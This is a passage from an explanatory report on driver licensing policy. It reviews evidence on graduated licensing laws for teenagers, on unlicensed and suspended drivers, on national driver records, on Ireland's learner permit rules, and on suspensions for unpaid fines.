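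The results for 15-year-olds suggest that this happened. The model associated a ban on teenage passengers with 32 percent fewer 15-year-old drivers in fatal crashes, but only five of the states with passenger limits let 15-year-olds drive alone. In the other states, a ban can hardly have had such an effect, because 15-year-olds were not yet allowed to drive without a supervisor.

Adult drivers may also be a poor control for fuel prices. Morrisey and Grabowski (2011) estimated that a 10 percent rise in gasoline prices reduced deaths by 3.2 to 6.2 percent, with the largest reductions among drivers aged 15 to 17. Gasoline became much more expensive between 1996 and 2007. If that kept teenagers off the road more than adults, some of the effect of higher prices would be mistaken for an effect of licensing laws in a comparison with adults. Morrisey and Grabowski estimated the effect of gasoline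 prices separately and still found that strict programs reduced deaths among drivers aged 15 to 17 by 24 percent, while the weakest had no effect.

Chen's study has different weaknesses. It assumed that fatal crashes followed the same trend in every state, but Masten shows that they were falling in most states and rising in some. The choice of trend can change the result a good deal. When Dee and colleagues let each state have its own trend, their estimate rose from 5.6 to 9.8 percent. Chen's study also did not adjust for seat-belt or alcohol laws.

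Estimates for the most comprehensive programs can differ considerably even when studies use similar data. *Nationwide Review of Graduated Driver Licensing* (Baker and Chen, 2007) covered the same years as the 2006 study, which Baker and Chen had also worked on. It reported 38 percent fewer fatal crashes and 40 percent fewer injury crashes at age 16 under these programs. The reduction in fatal crashes was about twice the earlier estimate. Because there are so few strict programs to study, the results depend heavily on which ones researchers count as comprehensive and what they compare them with.

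Taken together, the studies suggest that a typical law reduced 16-year-olds' fatal crashes by roughly 10 to 20 percent, and that strict laws reduced them more. Masten's estimates deserve the most weight because they address the most sources of error. However, the dissertation also found 10 to 12 percent more fatal crashes among 18-year-olds, so the crashes of 16-year-olds alone don't show the laws' overall effect.

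### Pooling the studies

The 2011 Cochrane review *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* covered 34 studies and reported medians because the programs and methods varied too much to calculate an average. Among five studies of all crashes per 16-year-old, the median reduction in the first year was 15.5 percent, with a range of 8 to 27 percent. For injury crashes, the median reduction was 21 percent, with a range of 2 to 46 percent.

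*Graduated driver licensing and motor vehicle crashes involving teenage drivers* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) averaged results for per-person rates of crashes that caused injury or death. It used evaluations of 11 American states and one Canadian province and left out national studies. *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (Masten, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), a federal review, combined 14 studies, including three national ones, and counted crashes of every severity.

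| Age | Zhu and colleagues: rate ratio (95% interval) | Masten and colleagues (2015): change in crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.78 (0.72–0.84) | −16% |
| 17 | 0.94 (0.93–0.96) | −11% |
| 18 | 1.00 (0.95–1.04) | No reliable change |

Both reviews find the largest benefit at 16 and none at 18. A study that combined 16- and 17-year-olds would average Zhu's reductions of 22 percent at 16 and 6 percent at 17 to 14 percent, if the two ages had equal numbers of crashes before the laws.

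The Cochrane median covers only the first year of a law, so it is compatible with Zhu's larger figure for 16-year-olds. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that a new law applied to only about two-thirds of 16-year-old drivers in its first year, because the others already had licenses. If a 15.5 percent reduction came entirely from those two-thirds, the reduction would be about 23 percent once the law covered everyone. The match with Zhu's 22 percent is partly coincidence, because the two reviews count different crashes.

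The agreement between reviews is weaker evidence than it seems, because they must share many of the same evaluations. If those evaluations are biased, pooling them gives a more precise estimate with the same bias. Masten and colleagues note that single-state studies have mostly found reductions of 20 to 40 percent, while most national studies have found 6 to 19 percent. Masten suggested in 2011 that this gap may arise because researchers who find a small effect in one state are less likely to publish it. This affects national studies less, because they include states where the laws had little effect. The gap may also arise because national averages include weak laws, while researchers may prefer to evaluate strong ones.

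*Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* pooled five studies, two of which it describes as randomized trials, and got a ratio of 0.81 (interval 0.75 to 0.88), but rated the evidence as low quality. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* found no randomized evidence in any of the reviews of licensing laws it covered, so those two trials presumably tested something narrower than a change in the law.

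### Why the effects of single rules are hard to separate

The effects of two rules that start on the same day are as hard to separate in national data as in a single state, and more years of data do not help. Researchers need states that have only one of the rules or that adopted them at different times, and there are few such states.

Testing many features of licensing systems against few estimates can produce absurd results. Vanlaar and colleagues (2009) tested more than 20 features against only 48 estimates from American states and Canadian provinces. According to Masten, their model associated passenger limits with 88 percent lower death rates among 16-year-old drivers, and exemptions for family members with 728 percent higher rates. An exemption could not plausibly cause an increase that large.

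Chen and colleagues compared combinations of rules. Only combinations with a waiting period of at least three months, a night limit, and either a passenger limit or at least 30 hours of supervised driving had statistically significant reductions in fatal crashes. Programs that added only the passenger limit had 21 percent fewer fatal crashes, those that added only the hours had 18 percent fewer, and those with both had 16 percent fewer. The differences among these three figures are well within chance, so they do not mean that adding a rule does harm, and Chen and colleagues could not tell which additions mattered.

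Two later analyses tried to estimate each rule's own effect: the study by McCartt and colleagues, and Masten, Foss and Marshall's *Graduated driver licensing program component calibrations and their association with fatal crash* (2013). The latter used fatal crashes of 16- and 17-year-old drivers from all states between 1986 and 2007. NHTSA's *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (2015), a summary of the federal review, also lists results by rule, but most of them are for whole programs that included the rule.

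| Rule | McCartt and colleagues: fatal crashes at 15–17 | Masten and colleagues (2013): version with the best support | NHTSA: crashes at 16 under whole programs with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger limit | −21% if none allowed; −7% if one | One passenger for at least six months (clear) | −14% if none allowed; −24% if one |
| Night limit | −16% from 10 p.m.; −12% from midnight | 10 p.m. or earlier (mixed) | −19% from midnight |
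| Waiting period as a learner | No effect apart from later licensing | 9–12 months (clear) | −12% for 6 months; −40% for 12 |
| Age for driving alone | −7% for a six-month delay; −13% for a year | 16½ to 17 (mixed) | −22% from 16; −24% from 16¼ |
| Supervised hours | No separate effect | None | −21% for 40 hours; −15% for 50 |

The whole-program figures in the last column can be misleading as a guide to single rules. Taken literally, they would mean that 50 hours of practice are worse than 40. The 40 percent reduction for a 12-month waiting period may largely reflect results from North Carolina, which required 12 months and had a long-term estimate of 38 percent.

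### The evidence for each rule

Passenger limits have the most consistent support. The two national analyses support them, and the federal review found that limits of one teenage passenger for at least six months reduced fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers carrying passengers by 20 percent. The single-state studies had found no clear effect on these crashes, which the rule is meant to prevent. It is less clear whether a complete ban works better than a limit of one. A ban should prevent more crashes if teenagers obey it, but they may be more likely to ignore a rule that stops them giving even one friend a ride.

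The best national evidence on night limits again comes from looking at particular kinds of crashes. Morrisey, Grabowski and colleagues (2006), in *The Strength of Graduated Drivers License Programs and Fatalities among Teen Drivers*, found that laws rated "fair" reduced night deaths among drivers aged 15 to 17 by 12.6 percent (interval 1.2 to 23.9) and had no effect on daytime deaths. Most other explanations, such as a weak economy or fewer licensed teenagers, should have reduced daytime deaths too. However, some of these laws limited passengers rather than night driving, and a passenger limit might also prevent more deaths at night than during the day.

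The starting time of a night limit probably matters, but nobody has established the best one. The federal review found no reliable reduction in night crashes from limits that start at midnight, although Michigan and New Jersey had recorded large reductions. This is weak evidence against midnight limits because the review had few results to combine. According to IIHS, 35 percent of deaths in teenage drivers' crashes in 2024 occurred between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m., and another 18 percent between 6 and 9 p.m. An earlier start therefore covers more of the deaths, but also more trips home from jobs and sports practice. McCartt's figures run from 9 percent for a 1 a.m. start to 20 percent for 8 p.m., but they are less precise evidence for an earlier start than they appear, because they come from a model in which every extra hour has the same proportional effect.

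The same straight-line assumption may explain part of the disagreement about waiting periods. McCartt and colleagues fitted a straight line through waiting periods of every length, which can miss the benefit if three or six months do little and nine or more do a lot. Masten and colleagues grouped the periods by length and found clear support for nine to 12 months. Consistent with this, the federal review found no reliable effect for periods of up to six months. McCartt's model also held the starting age constant. A learner who gets a permit at 15 and must wait a year cannot drive alone until 16. The model counts the effect of that delay under the age rule rather than the waiting period, a distinction that may not matter to a legislature that wants fewer crashes at 16.

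Raising the age for driving alone almost certainly reduces crashes at the ages it affects, but the effect of a small change is hard to detect. In Chen's study, states with only age rules had 5 percent fewer fatal crashes at age 16, with an interval from 15 percent fewer to 8 percent more.

*Unintended Consequences of Early Driving Access* (Massahi, 2025) suggests that a higher starting age could have benefits beyond reducing crashes. It compared states from 1999 to 2020 and found that those allowing learner's permits before 16 had 1.33 more drug-related deaths a year per 100,000 girls aged 15 to 19, and more deaths related to mental health. This would be a surprising effect of a permit that requires an adult in the car. Drug deaths also rose at very different times and speeds across states during those years, for reasons unrelated to licensing, so the finding needs confirmation before it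 influences licensing ages.

Supervised hours have the weakest support. Neither national analysis found a benefit from requiring more of them. One likely reason is enforcement. Chen and colleagues point out that a licensing office enforces a waiting period by not issuing the next license early, while required hours depend on what parents do and what they are willing to sign. The studies compare states that require 50 hours with states that require fewer, and families in both may practice about the same amount. The requirement would then look ineffective whether or not 50 hours of actual practice makes a new driver safer.

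## Whether graduated licensing prevents crashes or postpones them

If graduated licensing only moves teenagers' most dangerous months of driving from age 16 to age 18, studies that count crashes at 16 and 17 will exaggerate its benefit.

The best-known evidence that this happens comes from *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011), a journal article by Masten, Foss and Marshall based on Masten's dissertation. They counted drivers aged 16 to 19 in fatal crashes in every state for each quarter from 1986 to 2007. They then compared quarters in which a state had a strong law, meaning a learner stage followed by both a night limit and a passenger limit, with quarters in which it had none of these. The last column of the table is the average rate multiplied by the estimated percentage change.

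| Age | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people, 1986–2007 | Rate ratio under strong laws (95% interval) | Change per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | 0.74 (0.65–0.84) | −7.3 |
| 17 | 36.9 | 0.91 (0.83–1.01) | −3.3 |
| 18 | 46.2 | 1.12 (1.01–1.23) | +5.5 |
| 19 | 44.0 | 1.05 (0.98–1.13) | +2.2 |

Fatal crashes are 64 percent more common at 18 than at 16, so a 12 percent increase at 18 cancels three-quarters of a 26 percent reduction at 16. Without a strong law, about 155 of every 100,000 people would be drivers in fatal crashes over the four ages combined. With one, about 152 would be, a reduction of 2 percent. The article's estimate for the same ages is a 3 percent reduction, with an interval from 8 percent fewer to 3 percent more. The data are therefore consistent with a modest net benefit, no benefit or a small net harm.

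The journal's press release, *Stronger teen graduated driver licensing program show mixed results* (2011), gives national totals for strong and weak laws together. Since 1996 the laws had been associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 1,086 more fatal crashes among 18-year-olds. A draft of the article in Masten's dissertation adds the estimates for 17 and 19, and concludes that 75 percent of the reduction among younger teenagers was "merely delayed rather than prevented." This conclusion goes further than the data allow, because they don't identify the extra crashes at 18 as postponed ones, and the estimates for 17 and 19 could be due to chance.

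### Did fatal crashes at 18 increase?

The actual fatal crash rate among 18-year-olds was lower under graduated licensing than without it, as at the other three ages. At 19, the rate was 51.5 per 100,000 without any special rules and 37.2 under strong laws, according to Masten's dissertation. The rate under strong laws was therefore 28 percent lower before adjustment, but 5 percent higher after it. An "increase" in this study means that the rate fell by less than the model predicted from each state's trend, unemployment, fuel use, other traffic laws and adult crash rates.

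Some adjustment is necessary, but a fairly small error in the predicted decline could produce a 12 percent increase. Masten tried several adult control groups and reported that no estimate changed by 10 percent or more. That isn't very reassuring about age 18, where a change of 9 percent would remove most of the effect.

Susan Baker, who co-wrote the 2006 national study with Chen, told HealthDay (2011) that the result conflicted with IIHS findings. The IIHS study had estimated 3 percent more fatal crashes at 18 under "fair" laws and 4 percent fewer under "good" ones, though either difference could be due to chance. Fell and colleagues found an increase in a separate national analysis, but Zhu's pooled estimate showed no change at 18 in crashes with injuries or deaths. In 2014 Foss, a co-author of the 2011 article, and colleagues wrote that more recent studies had generally not found an increase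 in crashes at 18.

An increase of 12 percent therefore looks too high, though a smaller one is possible. If strong laws have the estimated effects at 16 and 17 and none at 18 or 19, the same calculation gives a 7 percent reduction over the four years instead of 2 percent.

### Lost practice and late starters

Masten, Foss and Marshall suggested that teenagers under graduated licensing reach 18 with less experience of driving alone. A learner with a parent in the next seat practises handling a car and reading traffic, but not being fully responsible for the car. If this lost experience matters, people who went through graduated licensing should crash more at 18 than drivers did at that age before it was introduced.

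Foss and colleagues' records of new drivers' first three years in California and North Carolina allow a rough check. People licensed at 16 were 18 or 19 in their third year. Among Californians who had not crashed in their first two years, the share who crashed in the third was 10.0 percent before the law and 8.9 percent after it. In North Carolina the share fell from 12.6 to 11.1 percent. These figures do not suggest that graduates of the new system were worse drivers at 18. However, they cover crashes of all severities, and the share fell even more among adult beginners in North Carolina, so a general improvement could hide a small loss of skill.

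The other main possibility is that teenagers wait until 18, when most states' rules no longer apply, which would mean more complete beginners at that age. Licensing records show such a shift. Masten found that after California's law, the share of people licensed to drive alone was 7 percentage points lower at 16 and 4 points lower at 17, but 2 points higher at 18 and 4 points higher at 19. In the data of Foss and colleagues, the share of new drivers who started at 18 rose from 11 to 15 percent in California and from 7 to 12 percent in North Carolina.

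These figures do not show why people started later. Tefft, Williams and Grabowski (2014) studied the reasons in *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20*, using a 2012 national survey of 1,039 people. Only 54 percent had gotten a license before turning 18. The others rated possible reasons for the delay, and the table gives the share who called each one somewhat or very important.

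| Reason for not getting a license sooner | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not have a car | 44% |
| Could get around without driving | 39% |
| Gas was too expensive | 36% |
| Just didn't get around to it | 35% |
| Special requirements made it hard at a younger age | 23% |
| Did not want a license with special restrictions | 21% |

Of the 19- and 20-year-olds who had no license at 18, only 32 percent got one before 19, which suggests that most were not just waiting for the rules to expire when they turned 18. Those who complained about the rules were hardly more likely to get a license in that year than those who did not. Late licensing also predates the rules. Tefft and colleagues cite a 1983 study in upstate New York, where the minimum age was 16 and fewer than 40 percent of young people had a license when they turned 17.

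They conclude that avoidance is at most a minor cause of delay. Still, about a fifth of late starters could be enough to matter. As a rough estimate, if 46 percent of people have no license at 18 and 32 percent of those get one within a year, about 15 percent of the age group start driving at 18. If the rules caused a quarter of these late starts, they delayed nearly 4 percent of the age group, or about 6 percent of licensed 18-year-olds. If beginners have twice the fatal crash risk of 18-year-olds with experience, fatal crashes at 18 would rise by 6 percent at most. Deliberate waiting could therefore explain part of a 12 percent increase, but probably not all of it.

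### Ohio's 18-year-old beginners

People who start at 18 usually skip graduated licensing entirely. In Ohio, applicants under 18 must hold a permit for six months, practice for 50 hours, and take 24 hours of classes and eight hours of professional driving lessons. Applicants aged 18 and over needed none of this in 2018, and fewer than 1 percent of them had completed the training. Walshe and colleagues followed 136,643 applicants, who had these crash rates once licensed.

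| Age when licensed | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first two months | Crashes per 1,000 drivers, first year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26.0 | 129.7 |
| 17 | 32.5 | 158.3 |
| 18 | 40.6 | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | 31.4 | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | 27.2 | 130.5 |

We would expect the high rate at 18 if the rules work, and Walshe and colleagues think the required training and permit period may deserve some of the credit. But people choose when to get a license, and that choice also appears to matter. In the table, drivers licensed at 17 had 22 percent more crashes in their first year than those licensed at 16, even though they were older and had been through the same requirements. The rules cannot explain that difference, which probably reflects money, access to a car, or how much and where people drive.

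Before any adjustment, drivers licensed at 16 had 28 percent fewer first-year crashes than those licensed at 18. Adjusting for neighborhood income and education reduced the difference to 23 percent, and adjusting for permit time and test results reduced it to 19 percent. Better data on each family might reduce it further. But the last adjustment may remove some of the rules' real benefit, since the rules require a longer permit period. The study had no data on mileage, and restrictions limited the younger drivers' mileage.

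Comparing crash rates before and after a law took effect better accounts for lasting differences between people who start driving early and those who start late. Before the California law, 8.0 percent of people licensed at 16 crashed in their first six months, against 7.3 percent of those licensed at 18. Afterward, the figures were 7.6 and 8.3 percent. Relative to the rate for 18-year-old beginners, the crash rate for those licensed at 16 fell by 16 percent in California and 13 percent in North Carolina.

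This is better evidence than the Ohio figures that the rules made new drivers' early months safer, but it is far from conclusive. The laws may have changed which people start driving at 18, and when adult beginners were the control in North Carolina, the reduction was only about 5 percent. The advantage also faded, and after three years 30.8 percent of Californians licensed at 16 under the new law had crashed, compared with 29.2 percent of those licensed at 18.

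### Less driving or safer driving?

Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010), in *Behavioral impact of graduated driver licensing on teenage driving risk and exposure*, asked whether the laws improve teenagers' driving or only reduce the number of teenagers on the road. Driving less can prevent crashes permanently. If a 16-year-old avoids a crash by staying home on a Saturday night, the crash is postponed only if the lost experience, or a later start, makes that person a more dangerous driver afterward.

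Less driving could account for the entire reduction in injury crashes at 16. Dividing the pooled ratio for injury crashes per person (0.78) by the ratio for distance driven in the travel diaries that Zhu and colleagues analyzed (0.79) gives 0.99, or practically no change in crashes per mile. At 17, the same calculation (0.94 divided by 0.80) gives 18 percent more crashes per mile, which could happen if the laws left more beginners among 17-year-old drivers. The distance estimates are too imprecise for either result to be firm, but neither supports the idea that teenagers became safer per mile.

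Keeping teenagers from driving saves lives while the restriction lasts. Huh and Reif (2021), in *Teenage Driving, Mortality, and Risky Behaviors*, used records of about 500,000 American teenage deaths from 1983 to 2014 to compare death rates just below and just above the minimum age for driving alone, which varied by state. Teenagers a month or two apart in age are otherwise very similar, so a sudden jump in deaths at that age is good evidence that driving caused it. Road deaths jumped by 4.9 per 100,000, or 44 percent, and deaths from all causes by 15 percent. The results were similar in states where the minimum age was not 16, so other changes that come with a 16th birthday do not explain them.

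If the jump in road deaths at the minimum driving age lasted a full year, delaying a million teenagers by a year would prevent about 49 deaths during that year. In a 2020 working paper, Huh and Reif estimated that each additional mile driven at the minimum age carried six to nine times an adult driver's risk of death. Their method cannot show how many deaths would occur a year later, when the delayed teenagers began to drive. Since the jump appears at whatever age a state allows driving, raising that age would presumably postpone part of the danger.

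### The cost to teenagers and their families

Graduated licensing seems to change how teenagers travel more than how often. In Zhu's data, 16-year-olds made 16 percent fewer trips as drivers, but total trips fell by only 2 percent for 16-year-olds and 5 percent for 17-year-olds. Neither drop in total trips was statistically significant. Teenagers did not clearly shift to walking or cycling, which could have brought other dangers.

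Zhu and colleagues also cite a survey of Californian teenagers in which only 5 percent said the night limit did a lot to stop them from doing what they wanted. About 91 percent of license holders did not feel much inconvenienced by the night and passenger limits, partly because many ignored them. To cope with the night limit, 59 percent took a parent or other adult along and 58 percent drove earlier, but 44 percent drove at night anyway. Better enforcement would make the limits more of a burden on teenagers, and the limits also take up parents' time.

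There is less evidence on jobs and schooling. Huh and Reif detected no change in the probability of working or leaving school when teenagers reached the driving age. That is mildly reassuring, but comparing teenagers just before and after that birthday mostly measures immediate effects, and finding a job that requires a car may take months. National averages can also hide a serious loss for a rural teenager who works evenings and has no bus.

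More mobility can also harm teenagers. Huh and Reif found that fatal drug overdoses among girls jump 78 percent at the driving age, from a low base, but found no increase in poisoning deaths among boys. This makes the link in Massahi's study between early permits and girls' drug deaths somewhat more credible. Governing's *Teen Driving Laws' Unexpected Impact on Crime* reports research in which some graduated licensing laws reduced teenage arrests for non-traffic offenses.

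### Should the rules cover every new driver?

Extending the rules past 18 would remove the reason to wait until then to get a license, and would reach many people who now get the least preparation. Tefft and colleagues estimate that 36 percent of young Americans who get a license do so after turning 18. Among those who are black, Hispanic or from households with incomes under $20,000, the figure is 55 percent. Baker favored covering new drivers up to 20, as New Jersey does.

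The benefit of extending graduated licensing to older beginners is uncertain. Foss and colleagues found almost no change in crash rates among people licensed at 17, who were already covered, and therefore doubted that the same rules would help older beginners much. New Jersey and Queensland already cover older beginners, but evaluations there offer only modest support for doing so.

The cost would fall heavily on poorer families. Only 25 percent of young people from households with incomes under $20,000 had a license before 18, compared with 79 percent from households with at least $100,000. In Ohio, lessons and license fees cost $400 to $550. Walshe and colleagues warn that compulsory lessons for adults could keep people from driving at all, and suggest lowering the price for those who cannot afford them. A learner stage without compulsory lessons would be cheaper, but it would still delay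 someone who needs to drive to a new job.

Restrictions also prevent fewer crashes per person as beginners get older. In North Carolina under the new law, 13.1 percent of people licensed at 18 crashed within six months, compared with 5.3 percent of those licensed between 25 and 54. The evidence on passengers concerns teenagers carrying other teenagers, whereas a 35-year-old beginner may be driving children to school or working a night shift. There is a reasonable case for extending the learner stage and the night and passenger limits to new drivers aged 18 to 20, if lessons are affordable and work trips are exempt. The case for applying all of these restrictions to middle-aged beginners is much weaker.

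## People who drive without a valid license

About 16 percent of American drivers in fatal crashes in 2024, or some 9,100 of 55,620, had no valid license. This estimate is the weighted average of two shares reported in NHTSA's *Speeding* (2026), 27 percent among drivers who were speeding and 14 percent among the rest. Those without a valid license include people whose license was suspended or revoked, people who let theirs expire and people who never had one.

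The problem is old and does not seem to be shrinking. The share rose from 11 percent in 1998 to 14 percent in 2007, according to *Estimation of Fatal Crash Rates for Suspended/Revoked and Unlicensed Drivers in California* (Brar, 2012), a study by the state's licensing agency. A figure of 20 percent also circulates, but it is the share of crashes, not drivers. Between 1993 and 1997, 13.8 percent of drivers in fatal crashes lacked a valid license or had an unknown license status, according to ABC News' *Beware of Unlicensed Drivers*. Because the average fatal crash involved 1.5 drivers, about 20 percent of the crashes involved at least one such driver.

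### Most suspended drivers still drive

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' *Best Practices Guide to Reducing Suspended Drivers* puts the share of suspended drivers who keep driving at about 75 percent. *Unlicensed to Kill The Sequel* (Scopatz, Hatch and colleagues, 2003), a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, describes interviews from the 1980s with people in Tucson and Albuquerque who had lost their licenses for drunk driving. Of the 68 who gave complete answers, 45 (66 percent) admitted they still drove. The figure was 94 percent among first offenders and 52 percent among repeat offenders, probably because both cities put repeat offenders on supervised probation.

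These percentages count anyone who drives at all, so a person who makes one trip to the doctor counts the same as a daily commuter. Almost half of the people interviewed got rides from someone else, and those who drove often said they took more care to avoid being pulled over. Scopatz and colleagues report that only 28 percent of suspended drunk drivers get a ticket during the suspension, either for a moving violation or for driving while suspended. Ferreira suggested halving the estimated benefit of removing drivers with repeated accidents because some would keep driving illegally.

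### How dangerous they are

Nobody knows how many miles people drive illegally, so researchers cannot calculate their crashes per mile directly. DeYoung, Peck and Helander (1997), in *Estimating the Exposure and Fatal Crash Rates of Suspended/Revoked and Unlicensed Drivers*, instead estimated how much these people drive from the innocent drivers in two-vehicle crashes. A careless driver hits whoever happens to be there, so the innocent drivers should be roughly a random sample of drivers on the road. For example, if suspended drivers were 5 percent of the innocent drivers, they would do about 5 percent of the driving. If they were also 10 percent of the drivers at fault, they would cause about twice as many crashes as expected for the amount they drive.

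involvement ratio = group's share of at-fault drivers ÷ group's share of innocent drivers

relative risk = group's involvement ratio ÷ involvement ratio of validly licensed drivers

In California's fatal crashes from 1987 to 1992, drivers with suspended or revoked licenses made up 8.8 percent of the drivers who were not at fault, and drivers who had never had a license made up 3.3 percent. For the same amount of driving, those with suspended or revoked licenses were 3.7 times as likely as validly licensed drivers to cause a fatal crash, and those who had never had a license were 4.9 times as likely.

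Those estimates are probably too high. DeYoung and colleagues counted a driver as at fault if the police had cited that driver for a moving violation. But police rarely cite drivers who died, and whether they cite a survivor depends on age and drinking as well as fault. Brar used the investigating officer's judgment of who caused the crash, which lowered the estimates for the same years to 2.5 and 3.0. The results for 1987 to 2009 were similar.

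| California, 8,770 fatal two-vehicle crashes | At-fault drivers | Innocent drivers | Involvement ratio | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid license | 77.5% | 90.1% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Suspended or revoked | 13.0% | 5.8% | 2.23 | 2.60 |
| Unlicensed | 9.5% | 4.1% | 2.34 | 2.73 |

Officers may be quicker to blame a driver who has no license, as Brar acknowledges, but this bias would have to be very large to explain the result. In 1,345 of the crashes, a suspended or revoked driver collided with a validly licensed one, and the police blamed the suspended or revoked driver in 988 of them. If the two groups were equally at fault, the police must have blamed the wrong driver in almost a third of those 988 cases.

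A more serious weakness is that only about 10 percent of California's fatal crashes met the study's criteria. The method cannot use single-vehicle crashes, which were 61 percent of the total. The estimates also do not adjust for age. Forty-seven percent of the suspended and revoked drivers in the sample were in their twenties, compared with 26 percent of the validly licensed ones, and a quarter of the unlicensed drivers were teenagers. Some of the extra risk therefore comes from the drivers' youth. The ratios reflect what kind of people drive without a license and cannot show whether losing a license changed how anyone drove.

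### Whether suspension reduces their crashes

A suspension can prevent crashes even when the driver disobeys it. Someone who used to drive 12,000 miles a year and drives 4,000 while suspended should have about a third as many crashes if each mile is as dangerous as before. According to Brar, California's studies have consistently found that drivers have fewer crashes and violations after a suspension, although most of them keep driving.

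One of these studies, which Hagen published in 1978, followed 1,501 matched pairs of Californians with several drunk-driving offenses for six years. One person in each pair received the mandatory suspension or revocation, and the other avoided it by challenging an earlier conviction in court. The people who lost their licenses had fewer crashes and drunk-driving offenses, and the difference outlasted the suspension.

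Hagen thought the difference lasted because a three-year requirement to show proof of insurance kept reminding people to drive safely. But the two groups could also have been different from the start. People who can get a conviction thrown out may have more money and more reasons to drive, and matching the groups on official records would not remove those differences.

Many suspended drivers never ask for their license back. Of Oregon's first-time drunk drivers convicted in 1987, 50 percent still had no license in 1991, though their suspensions had ended by 1989. Among second offenders, the figure was 71 percent. In Ohio, offenders who got their licenses back had more crashes than those who did not, which Scopatz and colleagues call a paradox. This happens because people who need to drive a lot have the most reason to get a license back, and having one lets them drive more. Leaving people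 without a license also has a drawback, because they are seldom insured. In Washington State, 82 percent of the unlicensed drivers in fatal crashes had no valid liability insurance, according to the Washington Traffic Safety Commission (2026).

A state can also take away the car. Since 1995, California has allowed police to impound a vehicle for 30 days if its driver is suspended or unlicensed. In a study by DeYoung, first offenders whose cars were impounded had 25 percent fewer crashes afterward than similar drivers who kept theirs, and repeat offenders had 38 percent fewer. There was no strong evidence that the threat of impoundment deterred other people across the state. To make offenders easier to spot, Oregon put striped stickers on their license plates, which gave police grounds to stop the car. An evaluation found signs that the stickers deterred both the drivers who received them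 and others.

### Records that follow the driver

Withdrawing a license achieves little if the driver can get another one in a different state. Before the 1960s, an American licensing office that wanted to check an applicant had to write to every other state, and few did. Congress created the National Driver Register in 1960 so that an office could send one inquiry to a central file. *Drunk Driving and the National Driver Register* (Segal, 1985), a briefing for Congress, describes the register's limits. The 1960 law covered only severe violations. Congress extended it in 1966 to almost any license suspension or refusal, but inquiries and replies still went by mail. An applicant often had the new license before the reply arrived, and by then the state might not be able to find the person to revoke it.

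The Reagan administration proposed abolishing the register in 1981, mainly to save money, but changed its mind after meeting people who wanted to improve it. A 1982 law required a switch to electronic communication, starting with a trial in four states.

Faster communication does not help if a court or clerk enters the wrong information, or if nobody looks at it. Officials in Minnesota told Scopatz and colleagues that staff did not always code convictions properly, so some drivers could truthfully say they did not know the state had canceled their license. In Florida, police did not always check a driver's history at a traffic stop. A register also would not reveal a problem with licenses like those that agents in Delhi obtained for people who could not drive.

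### Ireland's long-term learners

Until the end of October 2026, a loophole in Ireland's rules let learners get a third or later permit just by applying for a driving test, whether or not they took it. The government had first planned to close it 13 years earlier. About 73,000 people were on a third or later permit, almost a fifth of the country's learners, going by the Westmeath Examiner's *Over 388k learner drivers on Irish roads* (2026). About 16,000 of them were on their third, according to The Irish Times, so about 57,000 must have been on at least their fourth.

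*New Learner Driver Rules To Take Effect Tomorrow As Road Deaths Rise* (Ducrocq, 2026) reports that, under the rules that began on November 1, learners can get a third or fourth learner permit only if they have taken a test in the previous two years. The fourth permit lasts one year instead of two, and there is no fifth, so learners must then start again with the theory test and compulsory lessons. Three two-year permits and the final one-year permit add up to the seven-year limit reported in *Laws around learner drivers will get tighter this weekend* (Cunningham, 2026).

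The new rules require learners to take the test but not to pass it. Someone who fails the test every two years can remain a learner for seven years and then start over. But examiners will at least see these drivers, and people who have put off the test for a decade now have a reason to practice for it.

The rules do little about learners who drive alone, which is illegal in Ireland. Two days after the rules took effect, the Irish Examiner's *Six-month driving ban for learner driver who clocked up fourth conviction* (2026) reported on a learner with four convictions for driving unaccompanied. Three convictions had not stopped this person, and an expired permit might not have either. One case cannot show how common this is, but if some learners keep driving after their permits expire, the number of valid permits may fall by more than the number of untested drivers.

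### Losing a license over unpaid fines

In the United States, 39 percent of license suspensions are for reasons other than road safety, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Reducing Suspended Drivers and Alternative Reinstatement Best Practices Edition 3*. These reasons include unpaid fines, missed court dates, truancy and library fines.

Gebers and DeYoung (2002), in *An Examination of the Characteristics and Traffic Risk of Drivers Suspended/Revoked*, checked whether people with suspended or revoked licenses are dangerous drivers. They took everyone whose license California suspended or revoked in 2001, grouped them by the reason, and counted their crashes and convictions over the previous three years. The table compares some of these groups with a random sample of validly licensed drivers, whose figures are set at 1.

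| Reason for losing the license | All crashes | Crashes with injury or death | Traffic convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many traffic offenses or at-fault crashes | 5.49 | 8.25 | 14.04 |
| Driving under the influence | 2.11 | 2.85 | 4.38 |
| Missed court date, unpaid fine or fraudulent application | 1.89 | 2.45 | 6.84 |
| Unpaid child support | 1.32 | 1.71 | 3.12 |
| None (validly licensed men under 25) | 1.33 | 1.37 | 2.00 |

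Parents who owed child support had about as many crashes as young men with valid licenses, a group nobody proposes to ban from driving. Gebers and DeYoung concluded that suspension was the wrong punishment for these parents and that the law should not allow it for offenses unrelated to driving.

People suspended for missing court or not paying a fine had worse records, with nearly twice as many crashes as the average driver. A suspension officially unrelated to safety can therefore still apply to a fairly risky group. Their high number of convictions is less informative, since many of them presumably owed the fine for a traffic ticket. Gebers and DeYoung also warn against projecting any of these figures into the future.

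Even so, debt is a poor basis for choosing which drivers to suspend, and suspension can do them serious harm. Streetsblog USA's *License suspensions are devastating and they aren't making our roads safer* (2023), an opinion piece, points out that losing a license as identification makes it harder to open a bank account, register for benefits or vote. Someone who cannot get to work will also struggle to pay the debt that led to the suspension, and driving there anyway risks further penalties.

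The administrators' association argues that these suspensions also take up the time of police, courts and licensing agencies, and make people take suspension less seriously. But a state that stops suspending licenses for debt loses one way of making people pay, and would need another.

### California's licenses for undocumented immigrants

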